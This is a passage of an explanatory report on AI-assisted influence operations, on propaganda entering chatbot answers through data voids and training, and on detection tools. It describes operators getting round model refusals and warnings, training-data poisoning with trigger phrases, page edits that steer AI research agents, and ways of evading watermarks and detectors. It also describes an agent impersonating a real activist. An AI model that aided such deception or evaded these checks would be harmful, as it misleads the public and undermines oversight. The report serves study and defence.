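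False identities have become easy to create. A Turkish technology company used Claude to build a platform for influencing Malaysian elections, with more than a thousand fake accounts on X. Its software made each account behave like an ordinary user for a while before using it in the operation. A reputation is harder to generate, and the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts, took its reputation from real people. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts that promoted the institute. Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that the institute's website listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it, and that much of its academic work appeared to be copied. The Russians behind the false research centre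 hired staff to gain credibility.

Language models have changed influence operations most in writing and translation. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites. The agency rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences, and seems to have changed sides according to who was paying. Goldstein and colleagues predicted this kind of propaganda-for-hire in 2023. The operators still chose the topics and often had to work around the model's warnings and refusals. In one case tied to Russian state media, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the warnings. Claude refused to help another Russian operator name real people as militants, and the operator attributed the material to anonymous sources instead.

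Language models can generate comments as easily as articles, and an operation can use those comments to fake a discussion. KPBS (2025) describes a China-linked operation that wrote both posts and the replies to them. The operation also generated criticism of a game, then an article claiming that the game had faced widespread backlash.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes China-linked accounts that posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. They posted generated comments and comic strips alongside links to genuine news stories. A second group of accounts attacked US tariffs and technology policy, and asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but never China's leader. Neither group attracted much attention.

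Reaching a real audience still takes people, money or an existing outlet. The Iranian operators had to convince editors. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) describes a Chinese operation whose articles appeared on Latin American news sites, sometimes as sponsored content. In the Central African Republic, a Russian operator used Claude to write scripts for a radio station that the Wagner Group had founded in 2017. The operation also sought airtime for the material on the national broadcaster, offering places on a Russian training programme for journalists in exchange.

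Operators use AI to build tools for tracking results, but these tools mostly count activity. The Turkish company's dashboards recorded millions of views and likes for one Malaysian official. The same software could generate views, and one request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. Anthropic could not verify any of the totals. A client who judged the service by such a dashboard would partly be measuring the activity of the operation's own fake accounts.

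Reports to sponsors are also unreliable, since their writers want to look successful. The China-linked operation that replied to its own posts also used ChatGPT to write a performance review of its work. The Russian in the Central African Republic used Claude to score the radio station's staff on their articles and recommend whom to dismiss. Language models make this paperwork quicker, which probably helps an operation keep its funding and discipline but doesn't bring it readers.

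### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI and Anthropic rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories based on how far the material spreads from where the operator first placed it. Ben Nimmo published the scale in 2020, before he became OpenAI's principal investigator of influence operations.

| Category | How far the material spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | China-linked posts about tariffs and technology |
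| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading further on them | The French agency's 70 news sites |
| 3 | Several platforms, and new communities on them | The three Iranian propaganda bodies |
| 4 | Media outside social networks | The Iranian false journalists, the Central African radio station |
| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people | The Russian false research centre |
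| 6 | A policy response, other concrete action or a call for violence | None of the cases described here |

According to The Decoder, no operation in OpenAI's first such report, in 2024, rated above Category 2. The Russian research centre was the first that OpenAI placed in Category 5. Johnson attributes the high rating to the fact-checks and official denials that its fakes provoked. Officials deny a rumour when it has become too widespread to ignore, and the denial may spread it further. But the scale measures spread, as a count of views does, so an operation can reach Category 5 without persuading anyone.

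The amount of text had little to do with the ratings. The French agency published nearly 9,000 articles and stayed in Category 2, while the Iranian operation reached Category 4 with about 100. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Anthropic says it stopped the agency's network before it could build an audience. The more successful operations had persuaded editors, researchers or broadcasters to carry their material. OpenAI said that both of the operations it exposed in October closely resembled complex operations from before the AI era, with AI making some of the work easier.

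The scale is less useful for state media, because a script read on air reaches the broadcaster's regular audience at once, without first having to spread. Anthropic found that state outlets had the widest genuine reach. Their reach varied, though, and one of the Telegram posts that Anthropic matched to text from Claude had only about 2,000 views.

### Whether machine-written propaganda persuades its readers

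Propaganda from a language model can persuade people who read it. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein and other co-authors took six articles from covert Russian and Iranian campaigns and had GPT-3, a model released in 2020, write new articles making the same claims. They tested both versions on 8,221 Americans. Of those who had read no article on a claim, 24.4% agreed with it. Among readers of the GPT-3 version, 43.5% agreed, and among readers of the original, 47.4%. The machine-written articles therefore achieved

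(43.5 − 24.4) ÷ (47.4 − 24.4) ≈ 0.83,

or about five sixths of the original propaganda's effect. When people edited the instructions or discarded the weaker articles, the gap closed. GPT-3 is far behind current models, so the result is a lower bound on what a propagandist could now produce. However, the participants were paid to read the articles and gave their opinions straight afterwards.

In September 2023, DCWeekly, a Russian-linked site posing as an American news outlet, began using OpenAI's models to rewrite other publishers' stories. *Generative Propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025) compared the site's articles from before and after the change. Afterwards the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and participants in a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive and credible as the old ones. Other things may have changed at the site around the same time,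 so AI may not account for all of the growth.

In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) of Graphika, a company that investigates online networks, compared documented operations with the 2023 forecast. Production had become faster and larger, as predicted, but they found flaws in the content, including broken text, poor grammar, stiff synthetic presenters and websites built from templates. Operators of CopyCop, a Russian network that set up more than 200 sites in 2025, sometimes left their instructions to the model in the published articles. A Chinese network that disguised articles from the state broadcaster CGTN as independent news left CGTN's logo in some of the pictures. Judging by likes, shares and comments, these operations reached few real people.

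That conclusion depends on the measure used. A network of about 30 pro-China YouTube channels collected 120 million views with AI-generated voices and pictures, although Graphika doubts that it drew much genuine engagement. France's agency for foreign digital interference considered CopyCop highly visible even though its posts got minimal response. Clumsy operations are also easier to find, so Graphika's collection is less likely to include operations that used the same models carefully.

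These studies are compatible because the experiments measure the effect on readers, while Graphika looks at the number of readers. If one person in a thousand reads an article that raises its readers' agreement by 19.1 points, the average effect on the population is only about 0.02 points. A better model can somewhat raise the effect on each reader, but the number of readers could grow a hundredfold before people's attention ran short, and the operations have mostly failed to attract readers.

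### What company reports can't show

AI companies see a part of an operation that nobody else does. Anthropic points out that a social network usually notices a campaign once its posts are circulating, whereas Anthropic may see it while the operators are still writing the plan. Nimmo also told Axios that OpenAI could not have linked the Chinese operation's posts on X to its articles in Latin America without seeing the operators' use of AI.

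But each company can monitor only its own service. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that China's strategy for influence operations emphasised Chinese open-weight models, which operators can download and run on their own computers, where no AI company can monitor them. The Chinese operations in American companies' reports may therefore be unusual. OpenAI could not explain why the operators in its June case had chosen an American chatbot.

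A company cannot always detect abuse, even on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that many requests, such as translating a text or creating a website, could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. Once the text leaves the chatbot, the company has to rely on public traces and what others share, like any outside researcher.

The published cases are also selected, and Anthropic states that it chose notable and novel ones rather than typical ones. The rise from Category 2 in 2024 to Category 5 in 2026 could mean that operations have become more effective, that investigators have become better at finding the effective ones, or that a rare success happened to come to light. In 2024, the 2023 forecast's lead author, Josh Goldstein, warned in GZERO Media's *Generative influence* against reading too much into a single OpenAI report.

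Companies also have their own interests. OpenAI needs data centres, and its June report presents some of the criticism of them as a foreign campaign. OpenAI published screenshots and acknowledged that the campaign had exploited existing public concerns. Readers can check the posts but not the ChatGPT conversations behind them. Even if OpenAI is right about the accounts, most Americans who worry about their electricity bills have no connection to China.

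### The dispute over AI swarms

In all these cases, people ran the operation and used language models as tools. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect this to change. Their paper *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, describes swarms of AI agents, language models that can act on their own over many steps. Each agent would keep a lasting identity and a memory. The agents would pursue a common goal, vary their wording, and adjust to people's reactions with little human supervision.

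They see false consensus as the main danger. People judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think. A swarm could join a community, behave like ordinary members for months and then make a fringe opinion look common. No single message would have to be very persuasive. Varied wording would also make the swarm harder to detect, as the 2023 forecast warned.

Simulations suggest that language model agents can coordinate an influence operation. For *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), Orlando, Luceri and colleagues built an artificial social network where some agents promoted a political candidate and others played ordinary users. Promoters who only knew who their teammates were coordinated almost as well as those who discussed strategy together. But the ordinary users were language models too, so the simulation can't show how people would respond.

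Leaked documents show GoLaxy, a Chinese company, trying to sell a system that it claims uses AI to collect data, profile individuals and write messages tailored to them on a large scale. These claims come from sales material, which is a poor guide to what a product can do. Researchers at Vanderbilt University, who made the documents public in 2025, found that the company had gathered data on 117 members of the US Congress. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy accept that the documents show ambition, but had seen no compelling evidence of a campaign using AI in this way.

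Skeptics argue that operators were never short of text. Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI did not solve the main problem of distribution, which is putting content in front of people in a way that seems credible. Anthropic's cases since then mostly support this view. Several had features of a swarm, including long-term memory files, automatic posting and hundreds of coordinated accounts, and most still attracted little or no genuine engagement. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) takes the middle position that AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that whether they influence public opinion remains an open question.

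Moltbook, a site similar to Reddit where the users are AI agents, offers a little evidence on how agents respond to propaganda. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) classified 673,127 posts and found that 1% were political propaganda. Ten agents wrote 24% of it. Only 6.6% of the comments under these posts were political propaganda themselves. This suggests that large numbers of agents don't amplify propaganda of their own accord, but the result may not apply to a swarm, whose operator would instruct the agents to support one another.

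The disagreement is largely about whether AI agents can attract an audience on their own, which operators have so far had to buy, borrow or hire. The Reddit experiment gives some support to the pessimists, who think agents can, because the forum provided readers for free. But those readers had come looking for counterarguments.

One of Anthropic's cases comes closer to what Schroeder and colleagues fear. People linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had a shared Claude-based agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and imitate his style. The agent then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators also sent a fabricated news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. They had taken over a network of people who already trusted each other. Anthropic rated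 the operation Category 2, but its scale measures public spread and would barely capture what happens in private conversations.

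## How propaganda gets into chatbots' answers

Most of the influence operations that AI companies have exposed found few readers, but a chatbot can repeat a publisher's claims to people who would never visit the publisher's website. The publisher doesn't need any access to the chatbot to do this, whereas an owner can slant the answers through hidden instructions, as may have happened with Grok.

Propaganda can get into a chatbot's answers in two ways. The model may learn the propaganda's claims in training and later repeat them without citing a source, or the chatbot may find a page containing them through a web search when someone asks a question.

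### Live search and data voids

When a chatbot with web access receives a question about the news, it typically writes one or more search queries. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and the system passes text from some of them to the model together with the question. The model writes an answer from this material and from what it learned in training, often with links. A propagandist therefore needs a page that ranks well for the query and that the model will use. Carl Miller of the British think tank Demos points out in *AI Manipulation* that a propagandist can do this without tampering with the model.

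A propaganda page on a well-covered subject competes with news agencies, newspapers and fact-checkers. A data void is a topic with few reliable sources, so a search returns whatever a motivated publisher has put there. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. The journalist claimed first place, based on a championship that does not exist. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the ranking. The speed suggests that they found the page through live search, not in their training data as the post's title implies, because developers don't retrain their models overnight. Nobody else had written on the subject, so nothing in the search results contradicted the page.

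*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the non-profit Global Disinformation Index (GDI), gives an example from the war in Ukraine. Russia's defence ministry claimed to have captured the village of Volnoye. According to GDI, this never happened, so mainstream outlets had nothing to report and only Russian state-aligned sites covered it. GDI asked Mistral Large eight times whether Russia had taken the village. Some answers said there was no evidence of it, while others stated the capture as fact. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the ministry's claim but added that every report it had found came from Russian state media.

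Business decisions can also create voids. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, notes that leading newspapers often use paywalls or block AI companies' crawlers, while state media from Russia, China, Turkey and Qatar are free to read.

Publishers can also make their pages easier for chatbots to retrieve. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes a Demos study of the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by the late head of the Wagner Group. According to the Demos team, hundreds of small technical details help the foundation's pages pass as those of a real organisation. Companies sell similar techniques to brands as "generative engine optimisation".

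Editing a trusted page is sometimes enough to change a chatbot's answer. Indicator reports that Hal Triedman and colleagues at Cornell Tech added as few as 13 words to a Reddit or Wikipedia page that AI research agents relied on, and the agents then recommended products that do not exist.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency for foreign digital interference, exposed it in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. NewsGuard counted about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The sites copy all their content from state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers.

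The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. Hardly anyone seems to read them. One of its English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month, and its accounts on X had 23 followers on average. The project concluded that the network was probably meant for language models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

The evidence for this intention is circumstantial. NewsGuard quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference there that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Dougan's claims appear on the network, but that does not show what its operators want. A cheap automated copying service could publish millions of unread articles because nobody stops it, or because the volume impresses a sponsor.

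Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues add in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025) that the network translates pro-Kremlin stories whether or not Western media have covered them. They argue that it would concentrate on obscure topics if it were trying to exploit data voids. This is a reasonable argument against the idea that the network targets live search, but a weaker one against the idea that it targets training data, where the aim might be volume itself.

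Leaked documents provide more direct evidence of intent. According to International Intrigue, Bloomberg obtained documents in which a Kremlin-linked unit described creating 200,000 German web pages to manipulate the sources that AI systems use. The documents do not show whether the effort worked.

### Text absorbed in training

Developers collect much of their training text from the open web, so some of the network's articles will probably get in unless developers remove them. The network's claims may also get in through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found 1,907 links to the network's sites on Wikipedia, in 44 languages, with about four fifths on Russian and Ukrainian pages. Wikipedia editors who relied on the linked articles may have copied their claims, though a link alone does not put the article itself into the training data.

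State media can shift a model's answers if the model is trained on enough of it. In an experiment reported in *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, researchers continued training Llama-2-13b, an open model, on scripted state news, other state-controlled media or general web text. They measured how often the retrained model's answers were more favourable than the original's. Training on Chinese state media made answers about China's government and leaders more favourable.

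NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes research in *Nature* which found that commercial chatbots answered questions about China's government more positively in Chinese than in English. The research found the same pattern for other countries with little press freedom. A government that controls most of the news in a language may influence models this way without trying to.

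Planting a narrow fault in a model takes much less text. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that a few hundred planted documents could make models of very different sizes produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Changing what a model says about the war in Ukraine is probably much harder, because its training data also contains a huge number of accurate reports. Corrections can get into training data too. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that including fact-checks in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers.

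### Measured rates from 5% to 71%

Since early 2025, several teams have asked chatbots about false or contested claims from state propaganda. The largest study, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), used software to write the questions and score the answers. NPR ran one of the tests with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites.

| Study | Questions | Answers | What counted | Rate |
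|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims found on the Pravda network, each asked in three ways | 450 from 10 chatbots | Repeating the claim, even with a warning to be cautious | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts, 10 of them on narrow claims | 416 from 4 chatbots | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Demos, in Nilsson-Julien, 2026 | 50 claims from a sanctioned outlet | 3,000 from 5 models | Endorsing the claim or treating it as a legitimate view | 16.6% |
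| NPR, July 2026 | 15 false claims, each asked in two ways | 180 from 6 chatbots | Anything short of a clear rebuttal | About 25% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Contested or false claims in known data voids | 128 from each of 2 models | Repeating the claim, with or without a warning | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |
| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | 6,000 questions based on Kremlin propaganda and news about Ukraine | Nearly 90,000 from 5 models | Agreeing with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10%, lower for ordinary news questions |

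The choice of topics probably matters most. GDI picked claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets ignore, so its 70% applies to data voids. Alyukov and colleagues also included claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and none of the answers about those claims linked to the Pravda network. All 34 answers that did came from the ten narrow prompts.

Alyukov and colleagues take this as evidence for data voids and against grooming, because grooming should have affected the broad topics too. The pattern does suggest that the links came from live search and not from a model trained on propaganda. It does not show whether the voids were filled by accident or on purpose, because both would produce the same result. The researchers think deliberate filling is unlikely for the Pravda network, for the reason given above.

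The wording of the prompts also matters. NewsGuard asked about each claim neutrally, then as if it were true, and finally in the role of someone trying to produce misinformation. A third of its prompts therefore tested whether a chatbot would help a propagandist, rather than whether it would mislead someone who wants to know the truth.

The scoring rules can also turn the same answer into a failure or a success. Claude's reply about Volnoye, with its note that only Russian state media had reported the capture, counts as a repetition in GDI's 70%. Alyukov and colleagues would presumably have counted it as not supporting the claim. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. As a share of all 128 answers, that is

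Claude: 0.70 × 0.28 ≈ 20%

Mistral: 0.71 × 0.48 ≈ 34%.

These figures are the more worrying ones, because they cover answers that gave the reader no reason for doubt.

NewsGuard's 34% also counts every answer that repeated a false claim, wherever the chatbot found it, so it doesn't measure the Pravda network's influence. About 151 of the 450 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 of the 450 linked to the network's false stories, and some of those rebutted the claim. At least 95 answers therefore repeated a claim without linking to the network. Two of the ten chatbots never cite sources, so some of these answers may still have drawn on the network. But the network copies its stories from other sources, and the chatbots could have found the claims in those.

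Small question sets make trends unreliable. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the rate at which chatbots repeated false news claims in general rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. But NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) put the rate at 20%, so comparing August 2024 with July 2025 would have shown a rise of only two percentage points.

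NPR's test is unusual because it compared chatbots with search results. Chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than the first page of results did, but the AI summaries above those results did so more often. People who don't ask a chatbot will often use a search engine instead, so a chatbot may be an improvement for them even if it gets a quarter of such questions wrong.

### What ordinary users see

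None of these studies measures how often ordinary users encounter propaganda. That would require a random sample of the questions people ask chatbots. Google told NPR that the test questions were "rare", which is plausible, but outsiders can't check this without the companies' data.

Suppose a chatbot repeats false claims in 70% of its answers inside data voids and in 1% of its other answers about Ukraine. If 2 in 1,000 questions fall into a void, the overall rate is

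0.002 × 0.70 + 0.998 × 0.01 ≈ 1.1%.

If 50 in 1,000 questions fall into voids, the figure is about 4.5%. Nobody has published the actual share, which probably rises when a rumour spreads faster than reporters can check it. Greene and Shapiro's questions, based on news reports, come closest to ordinary use, but software wrote them. Alyukov and colleagues ask AI companies to release aggregated data on how people use chatbots. Researchers would also have to ask each question several times because answers can change, as Mistral's did about Volnoye.

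### Keeping propaganda out of answers

An exclusion list prevents a search system from using known propaganda sites. GDI tested a list of 191 sites on Claude, using 34 matched pairs of answers. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the list and for one with it. But the list did not clearly change the answers. Ten answers agreed with the claim in one condition and 13 in the other, too few to show a difference.

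Blocking known propaganda sites is probably not enough to keep their claims out of chatbots' answers, because other sites carry the same claims. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders labelled 2,183 search results in nine languages. A blocklist missed most of the pages that supported Russian propaganda narratives, because mainstream sites carried those narratives too. According to NewsGuard, the Pravda network also keeps opening new domains. Developers who filter training data face the same gaps. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers excluded EU-sanctioned domains and the Pravda network from its training data, and also filtered the Russian-language data by topic.

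A system could instead judge each page by its content. In tests by Tonneau and colleagues, the best language model scored 0.73 on a scale where 1 means it found every propaganda page and flagged nothing else. Smaller models often mistook a page about a narrative for one that endorsed it. A filter with that fault could remove the fact-checks that a chatbot needs to rebut the narrative.

Source labels tell users where a claim comes from but leave the pages available to the chatbot. They help little if the answer is wrong. In one reply, Mistral named Russia's defence ministry as its source and still answered "Yes" to the question about Volnoye. Labels also depend on accurate citations, and Claude sometimes searched in a way that produced no citations. NPR cites a study in which about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries had no support in the cited sources.

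Context in the answer helps more, because readers can then judge how far to trust the sources. GDI found that Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 20%. The warning has to come early. When NPR asked about Ukrainian soldiers supposedly staying in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the invented story to a French magazine and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph. A chatbot also needs to recognise when ten sites are copying one press release, or it will present the copies as independent confirmation.

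Declining to answer is a chatbot's most cautious option. According to NewsGuard, the share of prompts that chatbots left unanswered fell from 31% to zero between August 2024 and August 2025, as they adopted live search. False answers rose by 17 percentage points over the same period, so correct rebuttals rose by 14, from 51% to 65%. Search therefore replaced the refusals with nearly as many correct answers as false ones, though the jump between July and August 2025 makes the exact split uncertain. A chatbot that declined only when it found no independent source could keep most of the correct answers.

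After NPR shared the queries that Bing's AI summaries had got wrong, Microsoft stopped showing summaries for them. Users still see the search results, which in a data void may consist of the same propaganda pages.

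## Detecting, marking and disclosing machine-made persuasion

Keeping propaganda sites out of search results doesn't help people who come across the propaganda directly. Other defences are meant to recognise machine-written text, trace the campaign behind it, or warn the person reading it.

### Text classifiers

A text classifier estimates from the text alone whether a language model wrote a passage. Some classifiers, such as the commercial detector GPTZero, measure how predictable the words are, because language models tend to produce words to which other models also assign a high probability. Others, such as GPTZero's competitor Pangram, are neural networks trained on large collections of human and machine writing.

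The best classifiers now work very well on long texts. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested detectors on 36,427 documents. Pangram and Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 English documents written by people, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but the research group Epoch AI got similar results with detectors available in June 2026. In its test, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. Free tools can be far worse. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, report that open-source detectors wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text.

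Machine-written text is harder to detect when it imitates a particular author's style. When Epoch AI gave models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style, the three detectors missed between 10% and 18% of the resulting pieces.

Short posts are even harder to detect. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) left out LinkedIn posts of under 50 words because they contain too little text for a detector. For *When Detection Fails* (2025), Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko trained models on up to 2,000 real tweets for $26 at most. On the tweets these models then wrote, GPTZero's accuracy fell from over 80% to about 50%, no better than guessing. Both the models and the detectors are now old, but an operator can still adapt a model privately and cheaply.

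People disagree about whether human text edited by a model counts as machine-written. One of the collections that Desai and colleagues used includes human texts in which a model changed only about 2% of the words, and they scored these as AI prose. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only when the editing passes a certain threshold.

### Why a good detector still accuses innocent people

Suppose an influence operation wrote 2% of 10,000 posts, all of them with a language model, and everyone else wrote by hand. A detector that catches 95% of machine-written posts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones gives

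hits: 200 × 0.95 = 190

false alarms: 9,800 × 0.01 = 98.

The detector wrongly flags only one human post in a hundred, yet about a third of the posts it flags were written by people. If the operation wrote 0.2% of the posts, the detector would correctly flag 19 and wrongly flag about 100, so five out of six flagged posts would be human-written. This is the base-rate problem, in which a larger share of a test's positive results are false when the thing being tested for is rarer.

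With the error rates that Desai and colleagues measured on longer documents, the 98 false alarms would fall to about one. But ordinary people use language models too, so even a perfect detector of machine-written text could not tell which posts were propaganda. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that nearly 25% of web pages contained AI-generated text by August 2026. If 10% of the 9,800 genuine posts were machine-written, a perfect detector would flag 1,180 posts, and only 200 of them, or 17%, would come from the operation. The rest might come from people writing in a second language or tidying up a complaint to the council.

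### Watermarks in text

A watermark is a signal that a developer adds to text as the model writes it. In the method Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, the signal is a slight preference for certain words.

A model usually has several suitable words to choose from. To watermark the text, the software uses a secret key and the preceding word to select a random part of the vocabulary, say a quarter, before each choice, and makes those words slightly more likely. The selection changes at every step, so readers don't see the same words again and again. Someone with the key can reconstruct the selections and count the favoured words. In a text without the watermark, about a quarter of the words would be favoured ones by chance.

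Take a text of 200 words, 90 of them favoured. The test compares this count with the 50 expected by chance and divides the difference by the standard deviation:

standard deviation = √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 6.1

z = (90 − 50) ÷ 6.1 ≈ 6.5.

An unmarked text would reach this score less than once in a billion times, so false alarms hardly matter.

Rewriting weakens the signal, because each selection depends on the word before it. If a paraphrase leaves only 30% of the original choices intact, the expected count falls to 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 50 = 62, and z falls to about 2. Roughly one unmarked text in forty scores that high. Short texts also give a weaker signal. A 30-word post with the same share of favoured words as the original text scores only 2.5, but ten such posts from one account, tested together, would score 8.

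Watermarking also depends on the cooperation of whoever runs the model. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) consider the method unsuitable against adversaries because it requires access to the generator. OpenAI or Anthropic could mark everything its chatbot writes, but an operator who downloads an open-weight model can leave the marking software out.

### Signed provenance records

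Pictures, audio and video can carry a record of where they came from. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera, editing program or image generator that follows the standard records how it made or changed the file. It adds a digital fingerprint of the content to the record and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone later alters the content without signing the change, the fingerprint no longer matches.

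A valid record shows who signed the file and that nobody has secretly changed it since, but not that the caption is true. A missing record doesn't show that a file is fake, because a screenshot doesn't keep the record and many devices never create one. The fake recording of Ukraine's consul in Ecuador would have had no valid record from a trusted device, but neither would most genuine leaks. The standard is therefore more useful to a news agency trying to prove its photographs are real than to someone trying to expose a forgery. It does little for posts and comments, since anyone can copy the words without the record.

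Platforms can use information about a file's origin to label it for users. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) reports that Instagram automatically labels images made or altered with certain AI editing tools. Such labels cover only content that the platform recognises. Researchers can't automatically search Meta's and Google's advertising archives for altered material, so studies of AI in paid political advertising have relied on small samples collected by hand.

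### Forensic work on a real campaign

Investigators who already suspect a group of websites can look for evidence of how the operators produced the articles. Icard and colleagues did this for the French branch of CopyCop, the Russian network that sometimes published its instructions to the language model by mistake. They compared 2,646 articles, published on 84 sites between December 2024 and December 2025, with 2,385 articles from the French press group SIPA Ouest-France.

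Leaked instructions or similar traces appeared on 50 of the 84 sites. In 115 articles the model commented on its own task, in 81 it adopted a persona, such as an expert with 30 years of experience, and in 42 it switched to English. Together these make up 9% of the articles. The counts are approximate because another language model searched for the traces and nobody checked its findings against human judgments.

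One article ended with the model's report on how it had carried out ten instructions, which included condemning President Macron and the Ukrainian leadership, speaking well of Putin and not mentioning other media. The report shows what the operator wanted, whereas a classifier could have shown only that a machine wrote the article. The rest of the collection fits these instructions. In the average CopyCop article, 11% of sentences contained quotations, compared with 32% in the average newspaper article, a difference that would be expected if the model had removed references to other media.

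Nearly 10% of the network's articles also shared more than half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% of the newspaper articles. People can recycle text too, so repetition is weaker evidence of machine writing than a leaked instruction. Still, the 2023 forecast was that language models would remove the copied text that exposes operations, and they had not done so in this network.

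To find out which model the operators had used, Icard and colleagues had seven candidate models rewrite CopyCop articles and newspaper articles. The method assumes that a model changes machine-written text less than human text, because machine-written text is already closer to what the model would produce. Security researchers at Insikt Group had attributed the CopyCop articles to Meta's Llama 3 family, including versions with their refusals removed. All three Llama models changed the CopyCop articles less than the newspaper articles, which supports the attribution. However, two Mistral models also changed the CopyCop articles less, and one of these showed the largest difference of all the candidates. Google's Gemma showed the opposite pattern, and Alibaba's Qwen showed no clear difference. The test can narrow down the type of model but not identify it, and it can only compare the candidates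 included. Differences in style between propaganda and newspaper articles could also affect how much a model rewrites.

General-purpose models can sometimes identify which company's model wrote a text. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For texts from eight other developers' models, no tested model was right more than 35% of the time. The best three attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, to Claude, possibly because its developer had trained it on Claude's output. An investigator who relied on this method could blame the wrong company, especially if the operator had used an open-weight model.

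### Account behaviour and shared evidence

An operation's accounts can reveal it even when its text does not. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) notes that early research mainly found machine-written posts by looking for authors whose behavior was automated or coordinated. Investigators can compare when accounts were created, when they post, which links they share and whom they promote. Dawkins and colleagues recommend combining such signals with the text, usernames, profile pictures and any linked content. Reddit's spam filters eventually caught most of the accounts in the Zurich experiment, although users had not suspected them.

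Fans, unions and party members also post the same message at the same time, so coordination does not prove deception. Investigators still have to show that the accounts hide who runs them. Operators can also adapt, as the Turkish company did by having its fake accounts imitate ordinary users at first.

Sharing evidence helps because no single organisation sees a whole operation. If an AI company passes on a draft, a social network can search for accounts that posted it and then find other accounts run from the same devices. The CopyCop analysis depended on this kind of cooperation. Insikt Group and the French agency Viginum had exposed the network, and SIPA Ouest-France gave the researchers access to its articles.

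Better tools for linking texts to people also threaten those with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents whose governments could use the tools to identify them. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 could name the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments from the text alone.

### Labels that say a machine wrote it

Lawmakers can require publishers to label machine-written text, instead of trying to detect it when it is undisclosed. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), 1,601 Americans read a message that a language model had written in support of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told each participant, at random, that an expert AI model had written the message, that a human policy expert had written it, or nothing about the author.

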